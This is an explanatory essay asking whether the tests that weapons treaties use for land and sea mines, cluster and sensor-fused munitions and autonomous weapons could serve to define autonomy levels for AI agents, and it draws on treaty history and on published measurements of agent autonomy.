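# Can the tests that weapons law applies to mines and autonomous weapons define autonomy levels for AI agents?

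## The question and the terms it uses

States have long written treaties about weapons that go off with no soldier at the controls. The rules on land mines and certain artillery munitions, and the draft rules on autonomous weapons, distinguish devices by who sets them off, who chooses their targets, and how long, how widely and how many times they can act. AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using software tools and acting on what they find, pose a similar problem. Companies and regulators want to rank agents by autonomy and put stricter controls on the more autonomous ones. It is an open question whether the tests from weapons law can define the levels.

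### Three devices

A mine is victim-activated if the person or object it harms sets it off through presence, proximity or contact. For example, a soldier buries and arms a pressure mine, then leaves. Months later, someone steps on the plate, a spring gives way and the charge explodes. The soldier chose the place and the designer chose the weight that compresses the spring, but nobody chose the person. The mine never moves, so its reach is a matter of metres, but it can stay live for years unless it has a mechanism that destroys or disables it. The same explosive would be command-detonated if an operator chose when to set it off, for example by watching the path and pressing a button.

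A sensor-fused munition is an artillery weapon that searches for its target. A gun crew fires a shell at an area where they believe there are enemy armoured vehicles. Above that area, the shell releases a munition that scans the ground as it falls and fires at an object whose heat or radar return resembles a tank's. The crew starts the process and chooses the area, but the munition's sensors determine which vehicle it hits, if any. The search covers a small area and lasts no longer than the fall.

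A drone that waits for a radar signal can take much longer to strike. An operator launches it towards a region where enemy air-defence radars may be, and it circles there. When a radar of the right kind starts to transmit, the drone homes in on the signal and dives. The operator chooses the kind of target, the region and the launch time, but the radar crew triggers the strike by switching on the radar. If two radars are transmitting, the drone's software selects which one to hit. Fuel and range limit how long and how far the drone can fly. It is a type of loitering munition, a category that also includes drones whose operators pick the target from a video feed.

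### Sensor, profile, activation, selection, engagement

The mine, the shell and the drone all use a mechanism that Richard Moyes described in *Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons. A sensor produces data about the surroundings, a device compares the data with stored conditions, and the weapon applies force when and where the conditions are met. No person takes part in this process, which happens within what Moyes calls an envelope of time and space. These weapons apply force to whatever meets the conditions. With an ordinary gun or bomb, a commander chooses where and when to apply force, and the weapon needs no description of what is there.

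A sensor, in this usage, can be as crude as a plate on a spring, which measures weight. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists weight among the things sensors measure, along with heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, sound and electromagnetic signals. The target profile is the stored description that the sensor's readings must match. For mines, Article 36 gives indicative figures of more than 10 kilograms of pressure for one that targets people and more than 150 kilograms for one that targets vehicles. The vehicle mine has the narrower profile because fewer things press that hard. A profile seldom matches exactly what the user wants to hit. A child can weigh more than 10 kilograms, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article that defends the lawfulness of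 many autonomous weapons, concedes that civilian construction vehicles may match the profile of an anti-tank weapon.

Activation is the point after which a weapon needs no further human act to strike. It differs from the trigger, which is whatever starts a particular action, whether a person, a clock or an event in the surroundings. Arming a mine activates it, and a footstep may trigger it a year later. Engagement means applying force to a target.

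The remaining term, selection, matters most and is the most disputed. A weapon is target-selecting if it determines by itself, after activation, which particular person or object to strike. A specific target, by contrast, is a particular person or object that a human has already picked out. A missile that steers itself towards a ship its operator has chosen does not select its target, so the ICRC leaves self-navigation and "locking on" to pre-defined targets out of its definition of an autonomous weapon system. The definition covers weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The law professor Aurel Sari, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the definitional core of such a weapon.

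Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols also cover mines, and in its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention's review conference in November did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

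### What an AI agent is

The term "AI agent" has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents*, and leading companies stress different things. OpenAI describes agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks on a user's behalf, while Anthropic describes them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. A script that pays the rent on the first of each month might meet OpenAI's definition, but it would not meet Anthropic's, because no language model directs it.

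A less demanding definition is enough for measurement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages, and cites the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent almost the same way, as software that includes one or more AI models, operates within an environment and takes actions in it.

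As an example of the loop, suppose a firm's owner tells an agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent reads the instruction, decides it needs the list of open accounts, and uses a tool to open the file. It reads the result, finds three customers overdue, and writes to each of them with an email tool. One customer replies that she paid last week. The agent reads the reply, looks up the bank record, and marks her invoice as settled.

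The questions about the mine also apply here, although the answers are less clear-cut. The owner's instruction triggered the first emails, but a customer's message triggered the search of the bank record. The owner named a class, unpaid invoices, and the agent worked out which customers fell into it. The counterpart of a target is the "object of action", meaning the file, account, person or system that the agent acts on. This term is new to this comparison and doesn't come from a published framework. The agent also has an envelope of time, usually a short one. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, worked for a median of about 45 seconds between starting and stopping. The longest one in a thousand of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes a few months earlier.

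### What a scale has to do

An autonomy level is a rank on an ordered scale of how much a system does without human decision. Such scales predate AI agents. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the agents that organisations build for their own use, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote operation of undersea equipment, and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that can support regulation. A scale must meet demanding requirements if a rule attaches duties to its levels. The comparison uses five, listed below, which do not come from a treaty or a standard.

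The first requirement is coverage, meaning that the scale must assign every system a level. If the only levels are for agents whose owner approves every action and agents that nobody can interrupt, an agent whose owner could stop it at any moment but rarely checks on it fits neither. Its developer can then argue that no duty applies.

The scale must also give each system only one rank, which is difficult because the same equipment can work in different ways. Article 36 (2024) describes an armed drone that in one configuration strikes a specific target under an operator's control, and in another takes its instructions from a separate computer and sensor system. A scale that ranked the drone as hardware would have to give it two ranks, so the scale needs to rank the whole arrangement of machine, settings and people. Anthropic likewise treats an agent's autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment,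 not a fixed property of a model. Its figures support this, since newer users of Claude Code let the agent act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%.

A scale also has to put its positions in order, and the order of the three weapons depends on what is measured. The mine can act for the longest time and the shell for the shortest, but the drone covers the most ground and the mine the least. Both rankings are valid, so a scale has to choose one or set a rate of exchange between time and area. Sorting weapons into kinds, such as victim-activated and command-detonated, doesn't require either step.

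Another consideration is whether an inspector can check that a test is met. With a mine on a bench, an inspector can measure how much force on the plate sets it off. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes a comparable check for agents, which scores the code that runs an agent without running the agent, avoiding the cost and risk of a live test. Feng and colleagues accept this kind of inspection as a preliminary step but object that code does not capture the interaction between agent and user, which they believe is what autonomy consists of. The model's supplier cannot always provide the missing information. Anthropic has no reliable way to link the separate requests that customers' software sends to its models into one session, and an agent that looks unsupervised to Anthropic may have a human reviewer later in the process.

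The last requirement is relevance, meaning that a system's place on the scale must reflect something that matters for harm or responsibility. There is a good case that selection meets this requirement in war. The ICRC argues that people who use autonomous weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. They must therefore judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and period of operation. With agents, independence and danger can diverge more easily. Anthropic had its model Claude score nearly a million tool uses from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated checks of whether computer systems were running properly averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9 for autonomy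 and 4.8 for risk. The scores are rough, and some of the actions may have been simulations. Still, a rule based only on independence would impose heavier duties on the system checks than on the chemical handling.

### Definitions and levels

A legal definition determines whether a rule applies, whereas an autonomy level describes how autonomous a system is. The two are easy to confuse because both use the word "autonomous" and both depend on what people do and what they leave undone.

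The US military's Directive 3000.09 gives a definition much like the one above, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that its categories rest principally on the human operator's role, not on the sophistication of the technology. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the Geneva talks, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. It settles a borderline case by adding that a system can still fit this description if a human operator set the parameters of the target.

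A definition can identify which weapons are autonomous without measuring how autonomous each one is. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* criticises the predominant definition of autonomous weapons because it covers the missile-defence guns that navies have used for decades and would also cover the robots in the *Terminator* films. That breadth may be acceptable to someone who only needs to know whether a rule applies, but as a scale of autonomy the definition has only two levels, covered and not covered.

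A regulator who already has a scale can turn it into a rule by setting a threshold. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* requires stricter governance at higher levels, and Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. Turning a definition into a scale takes an extra step, because someone has to say what would count as more or less of the thing defined. The US directive partly does this by distinguishing fully autonomous weapons from human-supervised ones.

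### The main positions

The argument for applying weapons-law tests to AI agents is that an agent's autonomy level should depend on what triggers each action and who chooses what the agent acts on. Feng and colleagues instead base their scale on the user's role, which ranges from an operator who directs the work to an observer who can only watch and, in an emergency, switch the agent off. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose 2025 framework Anthropic summarises, give each agent a profile along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

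The weapons tests are themselves disputed. The ICRC counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, which implies that a mine selects its target, but some states distinguish automatic from autonomous systems in a way that could mean mines are not autonomous. A defender of applying the tests to software holds that "trigger" and "target" keep enough of their meaning to classify agents by autonomy, while a sceptic holds that the terms lose that meaning once an agent chooses what to act on during open-ended work. Another dispute is whether limits on time, area and number of actions affect how autonomous a system is, or only restrict a system whose autonomy stays the same.

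## Mines: defined by who sets them off

States concluded four main treaties on mines between 1907 and 1997. All four identify mines at least partly by what makes them explode. The earlier treaties restrict how armies and navies may use mines, and the 1997 convention bans one kind.

### Contact mines at sea

Navies used sea mines extensively in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, and the danger to neutral shipping led to calls for international rules, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines, 1907*. The governments that met at The Hague in 1907 wrote in the preamble that they could not yet forbid such mines, so they agreed to restrict them.

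The US State Department's text of the convention applies to "automatic contact mines". It doesn't define the phrase, but the words ordinarily mean a mine that explodes when a ship strikes it. The convention would not cover a mine that an observer on shore fires through a cable.

The time limits depend on whether the mine can move. Navies may lay unanchored mines only if the mines become harmless "one hour at most" after whoever laid them loses control of them. An anchored mine must become harmless once it breaks loose, since it can then drift far from where it was laid. An anchored mine that stays in place has no fixed time limit, and the parties undertake only to "do their utmost" to make it harmless "within a limited time". If they stop watching the minefield, they must tell shipowners where the danger zone is as soon as military needs allow.

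Several of these rules were easy to escape. The convention forbids laying contact mines off enemy coasts "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping", so a navy that also has another purpose may lay them. Governments whose mines did not meet the standards promised only to convert them as soon as possible. The convention also applies to a war only if every party to the war has joined it. The law article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that, partly for these reasons, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since, although it influenced customary law.

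The same article notes that the convention leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetic field or sound without touching it. The drafters had tied their definition to contact, and engineers then built mines with other triggers. The later treaties on land mines use broader wording.

### Three kinds of trigger on land

The CCW's Protocol II of 1980 covers mines on land. The English text in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1984), describes a mine as a munition "designed to be detonated or exploded by the presence" of something, whereas the 1907 text required contact. Once the fighting ended, according to the Gesetzblatt der DDR, the parties only had to "endeavour to reach agreement" on information and help for removing mines.

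States amended the protocol in May 1996. The new version, which the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS) publishes as *Amended Protocol II* (1996), sorts devices by what sets them off. A mine is a munition on or near the ground that is set off by the "presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle". A pressure plate needs contact, while a magnetic or infrared sensor can respond to something nearby. A booby-trap is also set off by its victim. It "functions unexpectedly when a person disturbs or approaches an apparently harmless object", or when the person does something that seems safe, such as opening a door.

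Everything else the protocol covers falls under "other devices", which include improvised bombs and are "actuated manually, by remote control or automatically after a lapse of time". The weapons it covers can therefore be set off by the victim, an operator or a clock. A timed charge is like a mine in that nobody checks who is nearby when it explodes, but the user sets the time in advance and a passer-by cannot make it explode sooner.

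The categories do not cover every explosive weapon. "Other devices" must be emplaced by hand, so a timed charge that falls from an aircraft is not a mine, a booby-trap or an "other device". This gap matters little in a protocol on mines, because the general law of war still applies to the weapon. It would matter more in an autonomy scale that has to give every system a level.

Armies may not aim devices in any of the three categories at civilians, and may not attach booby-traps or "other devices" to food, children's toys, medical supplies or the dead. Because no one makes a decision at the moment a mine explodes, the protocol applies its rules to the earlier decision to place it. It defines indiscriminate use as certain kinds of "placement", such as on a site that is not a military objective or where the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

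### The same charge with a different trigger

The 1996 protocol still allowed anti-personnel mines. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), the talks had produced only modest limits because every state had to agree, including the heaviest users of mines. Governments that wanted a ban pursued it outside those talks. At a conference in Ottawa in October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, called for a treaty by the end of the following year. The Austrian delegation had brought a draft to the conference, according to a United Nations history of the negotiations (2010). In December 1997, 122 countries signed the finished convention.

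The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, as published by UNMAS, forbids its parties to use, make, store or transfer, under any circumstances, mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" that will injure, incapacitate or kill. The person who sets off the mine need not be the one it harms. The 1996 protocol defines a mine as a munition "placed" on or near the ground, but the convention covers any munition "designed to be placed" there. The change suits a treaty that also bans stockpiles, since stockpiled mines have not yet been placed.

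The convention does not ban command-detonated charges, such as the Claymore, which stands above the ground and throws fragments in one direction. US forces reportedly used it in Afghanistan in 2009 and 2010, according to *Understanding Landmines*, a guide by FCNL, a Quaker lobby group that campaigns against mines. If a soldier points such a charge at a path, its legal status depends on which trigger the soldier fits, even though the explosive and fragments are the same.

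| What sets off the charge | 1996 protocol | 1997 convention |
|---|---|---|
| A person walks into a tripwire | Anti-personnel mine, with limits on time and place | Banned |
| An operator presses a switch | "Other device", under the general restrictions | Not covered |
| A timer runs out | "Other device", under the general restrictions | Not covered |

A person's contact with the tripwire sets off the charge, as the convention's definition describes. When an operator controls the charge with a switch instead, they can look along the path, decide whether the people on it are soldiers, and let a farmer walk past unharmed.

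However, neither treaty requires the operator to look before setting off the charge. Someone who presses the switch at night on hearing footsteps has command-detonated it just as much as someone who has watched the path for an hour. The general law of war may prohibit firing blind, but the trigger test covers only whether a human chose the moment of the explosion, not how much that human knew.

### What counts as "designed"

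The 1996 protocol defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. The 1997 convention drops the word "primarily". Suppose a mine for use against trucks has a second sensor that also lets it kill soldiers on foot. Under the protocol, its maker can argue that the mine is mainly for trucks, so the limits on anti-personnel mines do not apply. That argument fails under the convention, which covers any mine whose design allows for a person to set it off.

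"Designed" is ambiguous even without "primarily". It can refer to what the maker intended or to how the mine will foreseeably behave. Many anti-vehicle mines have a tilt rod, an upright pole that fires the mine when a vehicle pushes it over, but a person walking through long grass can push it over too. Such a mine is also an anti-personnel mine if "designed" refers to foreseeable behaviour, but not if it refers to the maker's intention.

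Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices*, a fact sheet by Human Rights Watch, classifies mines by how they behave. It concludes that the convention appears to prohibit any use of tilt rods, tripwires, break wires and contact wires on vehicle mines, since a person could set these off by accident. Its examples include a tripwire-operated Swedish airfield mine, meant to deter aircraft from landing, and a Romanian mine with a fuze so brittle that a break could make the weapon function as an anti-personnel mine.

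The fact sheet draws no conclusion about many other fuzes, including magnetic, acoustic and infrared ones, because it lacks data on how strong a stimulus sets them off. Human Rights Watch relied on reference books and published papers, and asked governments to state which of their mines they considered lawful. So a test that an inspector can apply in principle may still depend on whether the owner allows access to the stockpile.

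National laws vary the definition further. Australia's act on the convention (Australian Government, 1998) describes a vehicle mine as one "designed, intended or altered" for a vehicle to detonate. This wording covers what a user later does to the mine as well as how it was made.

### Anti-handling devices

The hardest dispute concerned vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when someone tries to remove it. One example is a switch under the mine that releases when someone lifts it. Because a person sets off the explosion, the convention would ban these mines as anti-personnel mines if it made no exception. Under its exception, a mine for use against vehicles does not become an anti-personnel mine "as a result of being so equipped".

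The exception makes the definition of an anti-handling device important, and delegates argued over it in Oslo in September 1997. The draft, which followed the 1996 protocol, covered devices that activate when someone tries to "tamper with" the mine. According to the Landmine Monitor fact sheet, the United Kingdom proposed adding "or otherwise disturb". Norway wanted "or otherwise intentionally disturb", with support from Canada, Belgium, Chile, the ICRC and others. Sweden backed the British wording, but the United Kingdom accepted "intentionally" the next day. Supporters of the Norwegian wording said it made clear that a vehicle mine counts as an anti-personnel mine if an innocent or accidental act can set it off.

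The account's author, Stephen Goose, was deputy head of the delegation of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, so he was a party to the dispute. He reports that no delegation objected when Australia later asked the full conference to recognise a consensus that vehicle mines functioning as anti-personnel mines were prohibited. But the convention does not state that conclusion explicitly, and the fact sheet acknowledges that few governments have since endorsed it publicly.

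"Intentionally" also makes the device's status depend on a person's intent, which the device cannot measure. A switch under a mine responds the same way to a soldier clearing a road and to a farmer whose plough catches the mine. One question in the fact sheet is whether a manufacturer could prevent accidental explosions by design at all. If not, the exception protects very few real devices, and if governments keep the others anyway, the word "intentionally" has little effect.

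The United States tried to widen the exception further in Oslo. It had canisters that scattered anti-personnel and anti-tank mines together, and it proposed to permit these mixed systems under the definition of an anti-handling device. It argued that they endangered civilians less than the vehicle mines the draft already allowed. The other negotiators rejected the proposal. Under the text they adopted, an anti-handling device must be part of, linked to, attached to or placed under the mine it protects, so an anti-personnel mine lying loose a few metres away does not qualify.

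### Munitions with a remote switch

A weapon that an operator can switch on and off may still be victim-activated. A December 2025 memorandum from the US Department of War (2025), formerly the Department of Defense, allows the armed forces to buy "advanced area denial systems" that troops can activate from a distance when a threat is near and deactivate when it has passed. This wording could cover both victim-activated and command-detonated munitions. If the operator's signal only arms the munition, and the next person to come near makes it explode, it is victim-activated for as long as it is armed. If the signal itself causes the explosion, the munition is command-detonated.

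A munition could also have a setting that lets the crew choose between the two modes. On the plain words of the 1997 convention, this munition is an anti-personnel mine even if its owner always leaves it in operator mode, because its design allows a person's presence to explode it. Under the 1996 protocol, the owner could argue that operator control is its primary mode. The convention has to classify the hardware because it bans possession as well as use, and a munition in a warehouse has no crew or current setting to consider. A rule that governed only use could classify each deployment separately, as Anthropic does when it measures the autonomy of agents.

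### Fences and lifetimes

The 1996 protocol limits where anti-personnel mines may be laid and how long they may work, and meeting one limit partly relaxes the other. Troops who lay long-lived mines by hand must put them in a marked area, monitored by military personnel and fenced or otherwise protected to keep civilians out. They must also clear the mines before leaving, unless another state's forces take over these duties. An army forced out by enemy action is excused from these duties until it regains the area.

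Troops may use a directional charge on a tripwire without the usual fence for up to 72 hours if it throws fragments across an arc of less than 90 degrees. They must keep it right beside the unit that placed it, watch the area, and keep civilians out.

Anti-personnel mines outside marked areas need a limited lifetime. So do all anti-personnel mines that arrive by aircraft, artillery, rocket or similar means, which the protocol calls "remotely-delivered". These mines need two mechanisms. Self-destruction blows up the mine, while self-deactivation leaves it inert through the exhaustion of an essential part, such as a battery. The protocol's Technical Annex sets the permitted failure rates:

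- Within 30 days of being laid, at least 90% of activated mines must have destroyed themselves.
- After 120 days, the two mechanisms together must leave no more than one mine in 1,000 able to function.

If self-destruction fails permanently in 10% of mines, and the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up can fail in no more than 1% of those mines, because 1% of 10% is one in 1,000. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the Army is testing an autonomous version of its Volcano dispenser, which can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres. If these were all anti-personnel mines that only just met the standard, as many as 96 could remain unexploded after 30 days, and about one could still work after 120 days.

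These are design standards, and results in the field may be worse. FCNL cites the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit body, which found that self-destructing mines failed in the 1991 Gulf War at 150 times the rate the Defense Department had reported. Self-destruction is also dangerous. FCNL quotes a Ukrainian who described Russian mines going off around a farm about every 50 minutes, through the day and into the night. Either a victim or a timer can set off a self-destructing mine, but the treaties classify it only by the victim.

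The protocol is less strict about anti-vehicle mines. Armies must fit remotely delivered ones with comparable mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and the annex sets no failure rates for them. States that needed time to adapt could also delay the lifetime rules by up to nine years for mines they had already made.

The 1997 convention sets time limits for governments, but no lifetime that would make an anti-personnel mine acceptable. A party has four years to destroy its stockpile and ten to clear its mined land, and the other parties can extend the clearance deadline by up to ten years at a time. Until the land is cleared, the party must fence, mark and monitor the mined areas it knows of. The ICRC cites the move from restricting anti-personnel mines to prohibiting them as a precedent for new rules on autonomous weapons.

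### Article 36's objection to short lifetimes

In 2012, as CCW members returned to the subject of vehicle mines, Article 36 published *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons*, which questioned the reliance on fences and lifetimes. The paper claims that a victim-activated weapon will strike civilians and combatants without distinction unless civilians either cannot set it off or never come into contact with it. It considers the first condition extremely difficult, if not impossible, to meet. Vehicle mines react to weight, which the paper calls "a very poor proxy for military status".

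The remaining option is to keep civilians away, which a limited lifetime does not do. A mine that will destroy itself on the thirtieth day is as dangerous to a bus on the third day as a mine that lasts for decades. A limited lifetime fully protects civilians only if they stay away while the mine works, and Article 36 doubts that anyone can guarantee this. Fences and warning signs deteriorate during a war, and people who need to reach their fields or a market may ignore them. Outsiders also have trouble checking whether self-destruction works as reliably as armies report.

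The argument is strongest for the case that most concerned Article 36, mines on and around roads that civilians use. It is weaker for a guarded strip along a closed border, where an army can keep people out for a month. The paper also accepts that shorter lifetimes may reduce harm. The US memorandum states that mines which reliably destroy and deactivate themselves within a suitable time "appropriately mitigate humanitarian risks". That mainly addresses the danger that remains after the fighting has moved on, whereas Article 36 was concerned with the days when the mine is supposed to work.

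The paper also argued that if states accept a mine that strikes civilian and military vehicles alike, provided the total expected harm is proportionate, the same reasoning would permit armed machines that move around and strike vehicles at random. Nobody would have to approve any particular strike after deployment.

### Withdrawals and current US policy

The trigger-based ban now covers fewer European states. According to Global Rift, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the 1997 convention, most recently Poland on 20 February 2026, and 162 states remain. Finland plans to buy one million anti-personnel mines for €100 million, with production to begin in 2028 (Zaghloul, 2026, *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*). The 1996 protocol is a separate treaty, so a state that is a party to it remains bound after leaving the convention.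 The protocol's rules on fences, lifetimes and failure rates then become the main legal limits on that state's new anti-personnel mines.

Ukraine says it has suspended the convention for the duration of its war with Russia. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the campaign for the ban, describes this as unlawful. According to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, the convention has no suspension clause and does not let a state withdraw while it is engaged in armed conflict. Russia, China and the United States never joined.

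The United States had nearly given up anti-personnel mines under a 2022 policy that made an exception only for the Korean Peninsula, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The Department of War memorandum reversed that policy by removing the geographic limit and letting regional commanders approve the use of mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. It keeps the ban on "persistent" mines, which lack self-destruction and self-deactivation. Every mine that US forces activate, however they lay it, must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days and have a back-up in case that fails. This rule is stricter than the 1996 protocol, which lets armies lay long-lived mines in fenced areas. The interim rules apply until the secretary of war signs a permanent policy.

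In March 2026, weapons experts reported that US forces had scattered anti-tank mines over a village near Shiraz in Iran. FCNL describes this as the first major American use of such mines since 1991. The 1997 convention would have allowed even its parties to drop them, provided that only vehicles could set them off.

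## Sensor-fused munitions: exempted by five tests

In May 2008, a conference of 107 states in Dublin adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans these weapons, according to the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document* (2008). A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosive charges, called submunitions, typically dozens or hundreds of them over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and can kill people years later. The convention exempts a small group of weapons that also release explosive submunitions. To qualify, a weapon must pass five tests, one of which is that each submunition can find a target by itself.

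### From the gun to the target

Two artillery shells that qualify are the German SMArt 155 and the BONUS, a joint product of Swedish and French companies. Each carries two submunitions. Jenzen-Jones (2021) describes how they work in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, a study for the consultancy Armament Research Services.

The shell is unguided, so the gun crew's aim largely determines where the submunitions search. BONUS opens 800 to 2,200 metres above the area and ejects two containers, which slow the submunitions and reduce their spin before releasing them. A SMArt submunition brakes with an inflatable drag device and then descends under a parachute. BONUS submunitions have small wings instead and fall at 45 metres per second. The faster fall gives people below less time to react and reduces the effect of wind.

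Each submunition spins at a tilt as it falls, so its sensors sweep the ground in a spiral that tightens towards the centre. BONUS searches 32,000 square metres, the area of a circle about 200 metres across, in less than four seconds. SMArt searches a slightly larger area of 35,000 square metres.

During the search, the submunition compares its sensor readings with stored target profiles. The second version of BONUS, the Mk II, measures an object's shape with a laser and its heat with an infrared sensor, and both must match a profile. It rejects objects that are too high, too low or too wide. SMArt combines infrared with radar.

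If the readings match, an explosive charge folds a metal dish into a slug and drives it into the top of the vehicle, where armour is usually weakest. The BONUS slug travels at more than two kilometres per second and can pierce over 130 millimetres of armour. If nothing matches, the submunition destroys itself. SMArt does this at a set height, and BONUS does it after a set time or when it hits the ground. If self-destruction fails, SMArt's battery burns out, which leaves the warhead without power.

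### What each test is for

The convention defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Article 2(2)(c), which a schedule to British law reprints under the heading *Definitions of cluster munition, explosive bomblet etc*, excludes a munition from this definition if it meets all of the following conditions:

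1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each submunition is designed to "detect and engage a single target object".
4. Each submunition has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each submunition has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The article's stated purpose for these conditions is to avoid "indiscriminate area effects" and the risks from unexploded submunitions. Docherty (2009), in *Breaking New Ground*, links the first three tests to area effects and the last two to unexploded submunitions. Docherty, a lawyer who lobbied for the ban during the negotiations, explains that the weight test stops makers from shrinking submunitions so that a container can spread more of them. The tests rule out weapons like the older Ogre shell, which France has withdrawn. It held 63 submunitions of 244 grams each, according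 to Borrie (2009), in *Unacceptable Harm*.

The two tests on duds require mechanisms for self-destruction and self-deactivation, as the 1996 protocol does for scattered anti-personnel mines. Under the definitions Norway (2008) proposed in Dublin, self-destruction is meant to leave no unexploded object behind, and self-deactivation is meant to ensure that any object left behind is safe to handle.

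Negotiators had reason to want both a self-destruct and a self-deactivation feature. A study of the M85, some versions of which self-destruct, contradicted some governments' belief that either feature would make a submunition acceptable. The study drew on test data and on surveys in southern Lebanon, where Israel had used the M85 in 2006. According to *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008), it made a strong impression on many delegates. *Cluster Munitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) reports that experts think self-destruct features reduce the problem of duds without eliminating it. Even so, the convention sets no maximum failure rate, unlike the 1996 protocol on mines, so a submunition must have both features but its maker does not have to show how often they work.

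### How the negotiators settled the tests

The exemption came from governments that wanted to keep sensor-fused weapons. Borrie describes a loose group of "like-minded" states, mostly military allies of the United States, in which France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were especially active. One of their main concerns was that a ban would cover sensor-fused submunitions they owned or hoped to buy. The states that wanted no exemption under Article 2(2)(c), nicknamed the "teetotallers" by the organisers, were mainly developing countries, including Costa Rica, Indonesia and Lebanon.

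The conference's document list on the Convention on Cluster Munitions website shows eight sponsors of a proposal on Article 2, including Argentina, Costa Rica, Lebanon and Mexico. Costa Rica explained that the proposal would delete the exemption.

Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who led the talks on the definition, questioned the backers of each proposed exemption about its humanitarian effects. According to Borrie, many people in the room knew that most of the proposed criteria were a pretext for keeping weapons already in stock. MacKay's draft of 22 May had four tests. It allowed no more than nine submunitions, required self-destruction and self-deactivation, and required each submunition to locate and engage "a point target within a pre-defined area". It left out the weight test that Norway had proposed with support from France and the Cluster Munition Coalition, the campaign for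 the ban.

Delegates debated the draft on 26 May. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) shows that even supporters of an exemption disagreed about its terms. Germany said the aim was to ban munitions for area targets and allow those for point targets. Finland considered an exemption necessary but doubted the number and weight tests because they ignored future technology. Spain called the limit on numbers arbitrary and objected that the definition favoured one technology over others. The ICRC supported the weight test to stop states from getting round the limit on numbers.

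Morocco found "point target" too vague. Jim Burke, an Irish army officer who led the talks on the other definitions, presented two solutions, defining the term or rewording the test so that it needed no definition. The final text refers to "a single target object" instead.

On 28 May the conference president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, presented a complete treaty that included the weight test and told delegates that the text could not be amended. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Sixteenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) records that Jamaica still thought the exemption should be left out and that Honduras also had difficulty with it. Austria wanted later meetings to check whether the definition was meeting humanitarian concerns. No state blocked the text, which gave opponents of the exemption much of what they wanted, including help for victims and no transition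 period in which states could keep using banned weapons.

The Cluster Munition Coalition told the same meeting that the treaty banned all cluster munitions, because the weapons it excluded did not have the same effects as cluster munitions. Docherty likewise calls Article 2(2)(c) an exclusion from the definition, not an exemption from the ban. SMArt and BONUS have the same legal status under either term.

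### Four munitions compared

Jenzen-Jones applies the tests to five munitions, four of which appear below.

| | SMArt 155 | BONUS Mk II | CBU-105 | RBK-500 SPBE-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive submunitions | 2 | 2 | 40 | 15 |
| Weight of each | 6–7 kg | 6.5 kg | 3.4 kg | 17.3 kg |
| Designed for a single target object | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
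| Electronic self-deactivation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Result | Not banned | Not banned | Banned | Banned |

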